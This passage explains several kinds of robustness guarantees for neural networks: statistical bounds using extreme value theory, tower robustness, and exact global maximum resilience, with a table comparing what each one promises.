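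The gain depends on how well a sample reveals the extremes. After 4,600 random points, one can be 99% confident that at most 0.1% of further random points would exceed the highest value seen, but those points could exceed it by a lot. In the first section's example, a sum of 3,072 numbers that can each move by ε, the largest effect in 4,600 random draws would typically be about 200ε, while the true maximum is 3,072ε. To address this problem, Marzari and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, to estimate how far the true extreme lies beyond the sample, so their guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. They present their method as an addition to exact proof, not a replacement for it.

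Mu and Lim use a hypothesis test to give a statistical guarantee on the probability of failure for the network as a whole. Their measure, tower robustness, averages over random changes to each input and then over random inputs. It is named after the tower law of probability, by which these two steps give one overall average. Unlike a local proof, this guarantee allows some failures, and an adversary could look for them.

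A global guarantee can also be exact. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for the largest total change that a network tolerates at every input it classifies confidently. Inputs on the border between two classes tolerate no change, so Cheng and colleagues included only inputs for which the top class was at least α times as probable as any other. With softmax, this means that the top logit leads every other by at least ln α, or about 2.3 for α = 10, so the solver can work with the logits directly, without exponentials. In their experiments, the original class only had to stay among the two most probable.

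| Guarantee | Inputs covered | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Exact local proof | One chosen input | No permitted change alters the answer |
| Marzari and colleagues | One chosen input | The same, with a stated confidence |
| Mu and Lim | Inputs from the data's source, on average | A statistical limit on the probability of failure |
| Cheng and colleagues | Every possible input with a confident answer | No total change below a limit moves the class out of the top two |

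A guarantee for every possible input must cover arrays of pixels that look like noise to people, and networks can classify some of these with great confidence. The guaranteed tolerance can be no larger than the network's tolerance on the most fragile of them, so it may be far smaller than the network's tolerance on real photographs.
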